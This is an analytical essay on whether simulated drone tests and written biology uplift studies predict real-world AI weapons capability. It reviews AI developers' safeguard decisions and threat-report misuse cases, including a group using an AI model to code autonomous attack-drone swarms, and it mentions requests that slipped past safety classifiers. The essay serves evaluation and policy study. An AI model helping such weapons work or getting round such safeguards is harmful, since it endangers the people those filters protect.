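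Mistakes in the upper layers are often easier to survive. A working autopilot can hold the drone level if a control station freezes for a second, but the drone may fall if the stabilising software freezes for that long. Burke's flight is good evidence that AI-written code can run a real aircraft through an existing autopilot, but much weaker evidence that AI could replace the autopilot.

Drone-Bench's five sub-tasks also leave out keeping the aircraft stable, and Andon Labs used a drone that anyone can buy. Holder's movement task in *drone bench* did cover stabilization, but only in simulation. These flights therefore provide the least evidence about stabilization, the part of the software most exposed to errors in simulated physics. This gap may not matter much to someone whose drone comes with a good autopilot.

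It can also be unclear how much a person contributed. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a drone that uses facial recognition to follow someone around a house, passing through doorways and around lamps. It flies without human hands and "(mostly)" without human involvement, on programs built with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Programs "built with" AI could come from a model working alone or from an engineer who directs it, tests the result and asks for changes. This difference mattered in *Project Pilot*, where people working with coding agents produced the software that completed the whole job, while Fable 5's own software could not get the drone between rooms.

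### A reporter builds a drone

Matt Smith, a reporter with no engineering background, spent 11 months trying to build an autonomous drone, hardware included, with the help of chatbots, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026). His own account, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), describes a long struggle with the hardware and surprisingly quick progress with the software.

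Smith planned to use a kit, but the ones he wanted were out of stock, and another he ordered never arrived. He bought dozens of separate parts instead and learned to solder and wire them. Wiring diagrams were missing or wrong. The chatbots were also bad at guessing that he had put one of a dozen wires in the wrong place, a mistake a novice may not notice and so won't mention.

During these months, Smith spent a single day working on the drone's onboard computer. By the end of the day, it could recognise and track a type of moving object. He concludes that AI is good at code and poor at dealing with the physical world.

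The crash complicates that conclusion. After several failed take-offs in which the drone tipped over and damaged its propellers, Smith flew it by radio control and landed it gently. In late July he had it fly a programmed GPS route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, followed the route, returned to within a few feet of where it had started, and hit the ground at high speed. According to Smith, the drone followed latitude and longitude precisely but did not account for altitude.

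If he is right, the drone crashed because of its programming or settings, not a loose wire. A simulator that included height would probably have exposed the fault before the real flight. It would not have revealed the other problem in Smith's project, the misplaced wire, because a simulator models an aircraft that has been assembled correctly.

The July flight also didn't test the tracking software, which had impressed him most. He got that software working before the drone could fly, and the flight followed a fixed route. One good day of programming on the ground is weak evidence that the difficult software was finished, because we don't know whether it could have tracked anything from a moving, vibrating aircraft.

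The project also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody attempted the same build without AI. Smith says that, besides using chatbots, he consulted drone specialists in Africa and South Asia and hired a local expert to interpret their advice, although Mother Jones says he had only chatbots to guide him. Some of the specialists' advice was wrong too. His eventual flight shows what one persistent novice achieved with chatbots, paid help and most of a year, but we can't say how far he would have got without AI, using online videos and the same experts.

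Smith's difficulties also came partly from building the aircraft himself. Andon Labs bought a drone that could already fly, so its team never had to solder a circuit board or find a misplaced wire. When a ready-made drone can do the task, a factory has already done much of the physical work that took Smith months.

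## Is a simulated flight stronger evidence than a written protocol?

A good simulation is stronger evidence about a drone's flight software than a written protocol is about laboratory work, because the simulator runs the software, while a grader only reads the protocol. But a simulated flight doesn't test building the aircraft. Most drone evaluations also don't compare people with and without AI, so they are better evidence of what a model can write than of how much it would help someone.

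### What running the software adds

A protocol and a flight program are both sets of instructions, but a person has to interpret the protocol. If the instruction is to wait until a liquid looks clear, two novices may stop at different moments, and a grader has to guess what each would do. A computer carries out a program exactly as written, and the same program may later run on a real drone. Anthropic's simulated quadcopter used Betaflight, open-source firmware found on many hobby drones, so the models' code had to work with something close to an ordinary drone's flight controls.

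The result of a simulated flight also depends less on anyone's judgement than the score of a written protocol does. Zhang and colleagues found that biology answers written with AI were longer and more often formatted as lists, which might sway a grader. If a simulated drone misses its target by 20 metres, a professional-looking flight program doesn't change the result. People still decide how close counts as success, but they can apply the same limit to every flight.

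Simulation also lets a model learn from failure. Participants in RAND's exercise finished their plans without knowing which steps the graders would reject. The models in Anthropic's tests received a record of each flight and could correct their code before the next one, much as an engineer would.

We can compare two kinds of test by how often each passes work that would succeed in reality and how often it passes work that would fail:

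strength of a pass = chance of passing if the work would succeed ÷ chance of passing if it would fail

A pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by this ratio. Suppose one piece of work in ten would succeed in reality, so the odds start at 1 to 9. All figures in the table are invented.

| Test | Passes work that would succeed | Passes work that would fail | Strength of a pass | Chance of real success after a pass |
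|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written grading | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Simulator that includes most real faults | 90% | 15% | 6 | 40% |
| Simulator that omits a common fault | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |

A good simulator does much better than written grading here, but one that omits a common fault does slightly worse than written grading, even though it runs the software. Simulation's advantage therefore depends on how many of the faults that matter in flight can also occur in the simulator.

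### Faults that a simulator misses

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how hard it is to build a complete simulation, even with exceptional resources. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at nuclear weapons laboratories, who had well-established physics and some of the world's fastest computers. One designer said that even the most modern simulations left out "major pieces of physics". The laboratories did not use a new simulation until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests, and sometimes a simulation gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

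When a simulator gets the right answer because two errors cancel out, those errors may still add up in conditions that engineers haven't checked. Anthropic's account of its drone tests describes no comparison between its simulator and a real aircraft, so we don't know how accurate the simulator is even in familiar conditions.

Checking one part of a simulation doesn't validate the rest. The US Missile Defense Agency argued that its simulation could accurately predict how reliable its defences would be in a real attack, and pointed to its success in modelling missile paths. *Missile Defense Agency Confusing Video Games with Reality* (2004), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the programme, disputes this. The Union also objects that the agency assumed an unrealistically high chance of each interceptor hitting its target, which made extra interceptors look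 more useful than they were. Similarly, a simulator could reproduce a drone's movements almost perfectly and still poorly predict whether the drone's software will recognise a person through a rainy window.

Running the real software too briefly can also hide a fault. MacKenzie recounts how a Patriot air defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming missile in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. Investigators suspected an error of 0.0001% in how the radar software represented time. Such an error grows while the system runs. After 90 seconds, the longest flight Anthropic allowed in its vehicle task, it would be less than a ten-thousandth of a second. After four days it would be about a third of a second, long enough for a fast missile to travel hundreds of metres.

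A model that revises its program after every launch can learn from failure, but it may also gradually fit the program to the simulator's simplifications. Anthropic varied the starting conditions, but every launch used the same simulated physics. Such success can be narrow. In Wei and colleagues' tests of walking robots, most of the successful controllers failed when conditions changed. People writing a biology plan have less opportunity to tailor it to the graders' blind spots, because they don't get a score after each draft.

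The simulation leaves out some of the work. In Anthropic's vehicle task the drone began in the air, so nobody had to assemble it, calibrate its sensors or get it off the ground. Anthropic acknowledges that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now. A working program, like a sound biology plan, is useful only if the physical work also succeeds. Someone who buys a finished drone avoids much of that work, but still has to install the program and deal with whatever breaks.

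### A capable model and a novice with its help

Biology uplift studies measure people's success with and without AI, but an evaluation of the model alone measures neither. The table uses invented figures to show how poorly a model's own success rate can predict uplift.

| Situation | Model alone | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good code is already public | 80% | 75% | 85% | 10 points |
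| Novices can't get the model's program running | 80% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Novices can use the program as it is | 80% | 5% | 80% | 75 points |
| The model gets stuck, but a novice can help it | 5% | 5% | 50% | 45 points |

The model does equally well alone in the first three situations, but the uplift ranges from 5 to 75 points. Holder's view of drone control is close to the situation where good code is already public. Anthropic describes the expertise as scarce, which fits the situations where novices rarely succeed without AI.

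The last situation is also realistic. Anthropic reports that the weaker models were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner could help fix with web research and real-world tests. A novice may be less useful than the partner Anthropic has in mind, because someone who can't read a flight log won't know which line shows the problem. But it takes little expertise to find a working example online and give it to the model, which had no internet access in Anthropic's tests.

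Testing a model by itself is still more informative for software than for bench work, because someone can copy a finished program onto a drone without understanding it but can't copy the skill of keeping cells alive. Novices who can give a model the job and run whatever it produces should do at least as well as the model at the software part. However, Anthropic supplied a clear brief, a programming workspace and a working simulator. A novice would have to set these up, perhaps with the model's help, and would also need a model that wouldn't refuse the work.

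The METR post explains that a trial like Active Site's measures a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it. The trial also showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, this baseline will help researchers judge what the increase means for biosecurity. The drone evaluations have not produced a similar baseline, so they can't settle whether Holder or Anthropic is right about how scarce the expertise is.

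### Anthropic's defence of simulation

Anthropic calls the lack of hardware testing a clear limitation but says its results still matter, partly because its threat intelligence team has already found people successfully using AI models for this kind of work. Anthropic says it relies on those cases to show that the threat is real, and on the simulations to show how models' abilities are changing.

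This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the danger is purely theoretical. Real users have their own equipment, outside help and as much time as they choose to spend, none of which a simulator includes. But the cases don't show how much AI helped. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic describes the users more cautiously as "already perceiving benefit" from AI. People can find a chatbot helpful and still build a drone that flies no better than it would have without the chatbot's help, and without a control group we can't tell whether that happened here. The cases also don't show whether a 20% hit rate in simulation would correspond to 5%, 20% or 40% in the air.

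Anthropic's other reason for expecting progress on the tests to translate into real-world improvements is that the tests separate weak models from strong ones, while some of the hardest settings remain unsolved. These features make the tests useful for tracking progress, because once every model gets full marks, a better model can't score any higher. They are weaker evidence that the tests measure skill with real drones. The METR post notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across different subjects, so a generally stronger model will tend to score higher on almost any difficult test, including one that has little to do with flying.

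A ranking also doesn't show how capable any of the models is, so a reader can't tell from it whether they are dangerous. Opus 5 hit the parked car on 80% of simulated launches and Sonnet 5 on 5%. If real flights succeeded a tenth as often, the rates would be 8% and 0.5%, and all five models would still be in the same order.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction about another test in the same post, in which models try to link accounts belonging to one person using artificial social media posts. It regards the results as suggestive of differences between models, not as an absolute measure of performance in realistic settings. The same caution applies to the drone results. By contrast, Anthropic tested whether models could locate photographs using real pictures taken at known places, so Mythos Preview's median error of 37 kilometres is informative even without knowing how other models did.

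The models' ranking might also change on real hardware. Opus 5 tends to test code in its own simple simulation, which may help less in flight because such a simulation probably resembles another simulator more than it resembles a real aircraft. Flying programs from several models would help check whether the ranking holds. If four models ranked the same in flight as in simulation, the result would be fairly convincing, because chance would produce a match only one time in 24, compared with half the time for two models.

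A ranking can support a claim about absolute capability if at least one of the ranked models has a known result on real hardware. In *Project Pilot*, Fable 5's software detected and followed a person from a real drone. A model that clearly beats Fable 5 on those sub-tasks in simulation can probably do them on a real drone in similar conditions. We can't extend this reasoning to navigation, where Fable 5 passed in simulation but failed in flight, or to Anthropic's September tests, which included neither Fable 5 nor any real flights.

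### Which way does each method err?

Written studies can err in either direction, but in biology they seem to have overstated AI's benefit, since AI helped novices far more in Zhang and colleagues' written study than in Active Site's trial. The two studies set different tasks, so the gap between their results isn't a precise measure of the error. According to the METR post, we also don't yet know whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

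Simulated scores can also be too high, because a simulator may omit real faults, or too low, because a test may withhold help that a real user would have. For example, Anthropic notes that some drones in use have a separate component for a job that its tests left to the models' code. That component would remove the main failure in the harder settings.

These errors pull in opposite directions, so it is hard to defend Anthropic's description of its results as a floor if we apply it to real flights. A simple calculation shows what would have to be true:

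real success with help = simulated success alone × gain from help × share that survives the move to hardware

Suppose that help would double Opus 5's overall hit rate from 20% to 40% in simulation. If three-quarters of that success carried over to hardware, the real rate would be 30%. If only a quarter did, it would be 10%, well below the supposed floor of 20%. In this example, the floor holds only if at least half of the success carries over. Neither the gain from help nor the share that carries over is known for these tasks.

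The reasons AI did poorly in the laboratory partly indicate the direction of the error, though the biology studies can't supply the missing numbers. One reason was that models gave wrong DNA sequences. A similar mistake in flight code would often make the simulated drone crash or miss, so the score would already reflect it. Novices also struggled to know what to ask. That can't affect a test without novices, but it could make the results worse once people are involved.

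The warning from the biology studies applies most directly to manual skill. If someone has to build and repair a drone, a simulated score will probably overstate their chance of success, just as a good protocol overstates what a beginner can do at the bench. For software running on a ready-made aircraft, the biology studies give much less reason to expect the simulated score to be too high or too low. Fable 5's results in flight were mixed and don't settle the question.

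### From a flight test to actual use

A flight test would remove some of this uncertainty, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was similar enough to real use. MacKenzie examined this problem in his earlier book on nuclear missiles, which engineers had tested repeatedly but nobody had fired in a war. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes him asking whether we would find "a solid foundation of technical fact" if we dug deep enough.

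According to one reader's notes on MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a missile's published accuracy depended on instruments at the test range, the models engineers used to interpret the data, and assumptions about how far the result would hold in wartime. People who disagreed about those assumptions could draw different conclusions from the same flights about whether the missiles would work, though MacKenzie did not conclude that the figures were fictional.

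*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) draws on MacKenzie's work to explain a dispute over American missile defence. Between October 1999 and July 2000, the United States tried three times to hit a dummy warhead in space and succeeded once. Spinardi suggests that even three hits would hardly have justified deploying the system. In a typical test, the defenders knew what the target looked like and when and where it would arrive. The target carried a tracking device, and the decoys were easy to tell apart from it.

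More tests of the same kind would have measured the hit rate more precisely without making the conditions more realistic. The same is true of drones. Suppose a drone completed 100 independent flights in the office that *Project Pilot* used, without a failure. By the formula from ControlHarbor, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate there was no higher than about 3%, but we would still know little about how it would perform in a crowded street.

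Evaluators also can't test every situation. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) describes missile defence tests as "unavoidably limited in scope", and the Pentagon's head of operational testing said in 2000 that fully realistic flights across every possible scenario were impractical. Small drones are much easier to fly than missile interceptors, so drone evaluators can cover more conditions, but they still have to decide which conditions matter and how far to trust the results outside the conditions they tested.

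Public attention can make tests less realistic. Spinardi found that after a series of failures, the missile defence programme moved towards less demanding tests, partly because each one had to persuade politicians and the public as well as inform engineers. An AI company that flew drones in public might face pressure to make the test too easy or impossible, either of which can mislead, because a failure could disappoint customers but reassure regulators.

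The people who rely on a test may also be more confident in it than those who ran it. The notes on *Inventing Accuracy* describe MacKenzie's "certainty trough". People who produce a measurement know its weaknesses, committed users less involved in producing it tend to be more certain, and opponents of the technology are deeply sceptical. If drone evaluations follow this pattern, an official who sees only a hit rate may trust it more than the engineers who built the simulator do.

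Still, a flight test predicts real use much better than a simulation does. It includes a real aircraft and real air, and Spinardi points out that it gives developers feedback they can't get from simulations or from testing parts on the ground. Evaluators then have fewer differences from real use to allow for, most of them in setting, such as weather, lighting and crowds.

### What carries over from biology

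Nobody seems to have directly tested whether findings from biology uplift studies predict the results of drone evaluations, so the judgements in the table are inferences from the two sets of studies.

| Lesson from biology | Does it transfer to drones? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test that omits hands-on work is weak evidence about that work | Yes | Simulation leaves out assembly, wiring and repair |
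| Measuring uplift requires a group without AI | Yes | A model's own score doesn't show what people could do without it |
| Work can pass a test and still contain serious errors | In part | Simulation exposes many coding errors, but only under the conditions it includes |
| Novices may not get the best from a model | In part | This matters when a person has to direct the model or fix its work, and less when the model delivers a finished program |
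| Scores from non-physical tests overstate what novices achieve | In part | This is likely for building a drone, but uncertain for software on a ready-made one |
| Graders may reward longer or better-presented answers | No | Most simulated flights have a measured outcome, such as distance from the target |
| AI's benefit shrinks by a particular amount in physical work | No | The gap between two biology studies can't tell us how far to discount a simulated hit rate |
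| Researchers can't safely attempt the real task | No | They can fly a harmless version of nearly the same task |

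## What have developers decided without physical tests?

Developers have had to choose safeguards before anyone could say how well results from written or simulated tests predict physical ones. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biology safeguards in mid-2025, at least six months before Active Site published its laboratory trial. In September 2026, Anthropic announced new filters for weapons development, citing simulated flights and cases of people misusing its models as evidence.

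The companies acted in biology because they could not rule out the danger, and Anthropic acted on weapons because it had caught people trying to get AI help with them. Either can be a good reason for a safeguard, even without knowing how much AI helps.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft of a model. They are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it concluded that it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand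 in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard for any model that reaches the threshold, and for any model that it has not yet shown to be far enough below it. Written tests are weak evidence of whether novices would succeed in a laboratory, and under this rule that uncertainty favours applying the higher standard. The tests still affected the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less than Opus 4, and Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold.

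Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it was sure it needed them. It said it might remove or adjust them if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers. These are AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to block extended help with a whole project, because the experts it consulted thought that most of AI's contribution would come from repeated conversations over a long period. Active Site's novices had this kind of help for eight weeks. The classifiers also block some legitimate work, so Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

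### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The company treated the model as having "High" biological capability, which means it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and calls the decision precautionary.

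OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together push a model past it. This reasoning is a sensible guard against comparing each model only with the one before it. However, it works only if OpenAI knows roughly how far away the threshold is. The threshold concerns what a novice could do in the world, which OpenAI's tests did not measure.

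Two of those tests are labeled "wet lab capabilities", but both consist of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's other models on 108 questions about common laboratory protocols, but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. It did no better on 350 virology questions than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score. Its clearest gain came on ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.

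OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with an unrestricted version. The experts expected the model to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. When OpenAI published this assessment, Active Site's novices had been in the laboratory for three weeks, and many were running into the same obstacles.

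According to Fortune (2025), Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence, and a colleague said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI gave the same explanation, almost word for word, for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

### What the laboratory trial changed

Active Site's trial bears directly on the question Anthropic left open in May 2025. Participants could use Opus 4, among other models, with its classifiers off. More than four in five participants came from scientific or technical fields, much like the people Anthropic's threshold describes. AI made no detectable difference to how many participants finished the core tasks, which is evidence against a large effect from the models of that time.

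The trial does not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Participants could switch between models, so there is no separate result for Opus 4. The threshold also covers obtaining and using a weapon, while the trial supplied the materials and tested only laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns that the trial's results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The co-author who wrote about the trial for METR (2026) calls it a snapshot of mid-2025.

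The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Its members benefit from a finding that AI helps little. But the funders had no authority over the design, and because the trial was registered in advance and assessed blind, it is hard to see how this interest could have affected the result.

A simple rule shows why a reassuring trial might leave the safeguards in place. They are worth having if:

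chance that the model is dangerous × harm if it is × share of harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm would be 1,000 units, and that safeguards would prevent half of it but cost 10 units in blocked research and extra computing. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. A trial that cut the estimated chance from 20% to 10% would be important news but would not change the decision. The trial would have to cut the chance below 2%, and one that could easily have missed a doubling of novices' success can't do that.

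The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed also expected overall risk to rise less than laboratory performance. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the 2025 result, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without new evidence.

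Since then Anthropic has restricted more, and its main concern has widened from novices to experts. Anthropic says in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it has released the newest, notably Claude Fable 5, with limits on a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. This is consistent with its caution about Opus 4, which concerned people with only basic training. But a larger trial with novices, even one with a clear result, would not resolve Anthropic's newer concern.

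### Filters for weapons development

Anthropic says it introduced classifiers for weapons development after finding people misusing Claude for it. It published its simulated drone tests, in which Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20% of launches, at the same time as the misuse cases. It presents the tests as further evidence that such safeguards are necessary. In biology, by contrast, the safeguards came first, and Anthropic published its account of misuse more than a year later.

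Anthropic also gives no threshold for drones like the one for ASL-3. It argues that filters will be imperfect, because the same engineering has civilian uses, but that starting with imperfect filters and improving them is better than doing nothing about the risk. This is reasonable if the filters block few ordinary drone engineers, but Anthropic does not say how many they block.

The same rule can give a less clear answer here. Suppose one drone attack would do 50 units of harm instead of 1,000, and the other figures stay the same. The filters are then worth having only if the chance of danger is above 40%, so evidence about how well the software works in flight could change the decision. The share of harm prevented matters too. If most people whom Claude refuses can get similar help from a downloadable model, and the filters prevent only a tenth of the harm, they would not be worth having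 in this example even if the danger were certain. Anthropic expects the downloadable models to catch up. Observed misuse makes it much more certain that people will try, but it doesn't show how much harm an attack would do or what share of that harm the filters would prevent.

### The Russia-based drone group

In one of the misuse cases, a small group in Russia set out in mid-May 2026 to build a swarm of explosive drones that could choose and attack targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic believes the members were freelancers doing both civilian and military work, not a state organisation. It linked nine accounts to the group, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. The group claimed funding from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this.

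Anthropic could see the group using Claude to write and test code, running it in simulation, and loading some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic calls this hardware-in-the-loop testing, and it is one step closer to real flight than Anthropic's own simulated tests. But running code on a circuit board may test very little of what happens in flight, and Anthropic reports no flight test.

Some of the press coverage went further than this evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes software that "enabled drones to select targets", although it also notes that it is unclear whether the group tested the software in the field. The Insider more carefully describes a group that was trying to develop such a swarm. Anthropic is partly responsible because it wrote that the onboard model "could select targets", which reads like a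 performance finding, when the evidence is about what the group designed and coded.

The lack of a recorded flight doesn't mean that there was none, because Anthropic would learn of one only if somebody mentioned it to Claude or another source reported it. Suppose that half of all such groups fly their drones, and that 60% of those that fly mention it. For a group that never mentions a flight:

chance that it flew = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

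These figures are invented, but they show why silence in the records is only moderate evidence that the drones stayed on the ground.

In another case, Anthropic did learn of a physical test. A group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group came back to ask Claude why. We still can't tell whether the fault lay in the software, the rocket, or how the two worked together. A company may also be more likely to learn of failed tests than successful ones this way, because people whose tests fail have more reason to come back with questions.

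### Five biological cases

The same threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

| Subject | Claude's part in the work | Effect of the safeguards | Signs of laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application, and later the editing of research documents | Blocked the application but not the later editing | The later documents suggest that the research had gone beyond a proposal |
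| Avian influenza | Study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to weaker models | Files suggest that the group had virus samples |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Did not block it | The application describes high-containment facilities |
| Venoms | A database and computer-based design of new molecules | Mostly did not block it | None described |
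| Toxins | Computer-based redesign and progress reports | Mostly did not block it | None described |

The drone group's purpose was clear from what it was building. In biology, purpose is much harder to establish because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic says the people in the biology cases were working scientists and that it is not claiming they intended harm. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* therefore overstates some of the five cases in the article, and in three of the five the safeguards blocked little or nothing.

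The physical evidence also differs. The drone group was moving its code from simulation towards hardware. Some of the biologists probably already had laboratories and samples, but Claude helped almost entirely with paperwork, planning and computing. In the avian influenza case, Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The biology cases are good evidence that people with access to dangerous material want to use these models, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Claude made anyone more successful in the laboratory.

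Neither set of cases involves novices. Anthropic says the weapons developers already had expertise in the hardware they were writing software for, and the biological cases involve professional researchers. Its biology classifiers were meant mainly to keep novices from known weapons, which is why they let most of the venom and toxin work through. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting suits these cases better than stricter filters would, because a filter screens questions and can't assess the intentions of the person asking.

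Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical, so they only weakly support the argument by critics of novice trials that experts are the greater danger. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What a company can learn from its users

A misuse report can show that people attempted something and, in the clearer cases, what they intended. It can also show that they found the model useful enough to keep using. The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which few people would do with a tool they thought was useless.

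People can misjudge whether AI helps, though. Active Site asked its trial participants about AI's usefulness in the second and eighth weeks. Those who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A misuse report also can't show what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's threat report defines uplift as how much more harm a person causes with AI than without it, considering speed, scale and depth. But the "uplift" section of its account of the Russian drone project shows how far the software had progressed towards a working system. Experienced programmers might have reached the same stage without Claude, perhaps some months later. The grant application written in an hour is the closest example to a measurable time saving, but we don't know how long the scientist would have needed alone or whether the application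 was any good.

Counting cases is no easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a description of how its investigators work, lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways it finds misuse. The number of cases it finds depends on all of these:

cases found = attempts × share that use Claude × share that Anthropic detects

The threat report includes six cases involving conventional weapons. Even if every attempt used Claude, six cases could come from 12 attempts of which Anthropic caught half, or from 600 of which it caught 1%. More cases next year could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic also can't see some of the work. One weapons developer ran another AI model on its own network alongside Claude, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

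Anthropic is also reporting on itself, and it has conflicting interests. Serious cases make its investigators look effective and support its policy proposals, such as restricting the sale of advanced chips. But it has reason to play down how much its models contributed. It withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries to avoid exposing them to harm, which also prevents outsiders from checking its judgements. The most credible parts are probably those that embarrass the company, such as its admissions that some of the Yemeni group's requests got past its safeguards and that an operator it had banned in the chikungunya case returned within days.

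### Battlefield results and general AI models

Reports from the war in Ukraine cover real drones in use, which the simulations and the misuse cases don't, but most of the reports are about a different kind of AI. Anthropic explains that on current Ukrainian attack drones, a human operator selects the target and onboard vision software flies the last few hundred metres. Engineers built that software for this one job. The figures that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published in 2025 also concern purpose-built vision systems. Such figures can show that computer vision works on a drone in combat, but not that a general model such as Claude can write working vision software.

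Battlefield hit rates are also difficult to compare. Commanders may give new equipment to their best pilots or save it for targets that suit it, and either would make the equipment look better than it is. An uplift study avoids this problem by assigning people at random, but an army at war can't be expected to do that.

The Russian drone project shows how easily the two kinds of evidence could be mixed. It involved at least three AI systems. Claude helped write the code, a separate vision system was trained on combat footage to recognise targets, and a small language model on the drone was meant to choose its behaviour. If such a drone had flown and hit something, the result would have depended on all three systems, the aircraft and the people who built it.

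Purpose-built systems can also make a drone more dangerous while reducing Claude's role in it. Some drones in service already carry a separate tracking module. Someone who can buy one may hit targets far more often than Anthropic's scores suggest, but that part of the improvement would come from the module. A battlefield hit rate would be evidence about general AI models only if we also knew who or what had written the drone's software.

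## Should drone evaluations go beyond simulation, and how?

Drone evaluators should keep using simulation but also fly some AI-written programs on harmless tasks. Most of the reasons for keeping biology studies out of the laboratory are weaker for drones, and even 30 short flights would give a rough idea of how much simulated performance carries over to a real aircraft. Measuring how much AI helps a person would also require comparing people with and without it, which is slower and costs more.

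### Biology's reasons for stopping

Physical hazards are a reason for caution in a laboratory, even when the tasks are harmless. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that all participants had safety training before working at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment.

Machines can also injure people. Anthropic reports that in the first Project Fetch experiment, the robot dog careened towards one of the teams until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. But unlike an escaped virus, which can spread, a runaway machine endangers only the people near it.

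Evaluators can also reduce the danger by flying the drone slowly. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a 966-gram drone that reached 102 kilometres per hour. At that speed it has about 390 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the same as a ten-kilogram weight landing after a four-metre drop. At walking pace it would have about one joule.

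Aviation law restricts where drones may fly. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on civilian drones, cites Part 107, the US rules for operating small unmanned aircraft. Evaluators can largely avoid airspace rules by flying indoors, as Andon Labs did. Privacy law may still apply if the drone films people, but many useful tasks don't need anyone in view.

Active Site needed an ethics board's approval for its trial and for every later change, because it was experimenting on people. A drone test has no participants if a model writes the program alone and the drone follows nobody, but a study with novices would need similar approval. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who wrote about its lessons for METR, lists ethics approval among the steps that made it slow to set up. This delay is a reason to start early rather than stop at simulation.

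Cost is an even weaker objection. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The A1, a consumer drone that can follow its owner, costs $799 bundled with a watch and a ring that control it, according to Engadget's *Antigravity's Follow Me bundle adds accurate tracking and gesture controls*. The trial's budget would buy nearly 2,400 of these bundles.

That comparison understates what drone tests require, because it leaves out the people who plan and run them. The biology trial took four people more than a year, and Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A consumer drone may also not accept outside programs, so evaluators might have to buy a more expensive one. Still, physical tests don't always cost more than benchmarks. Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

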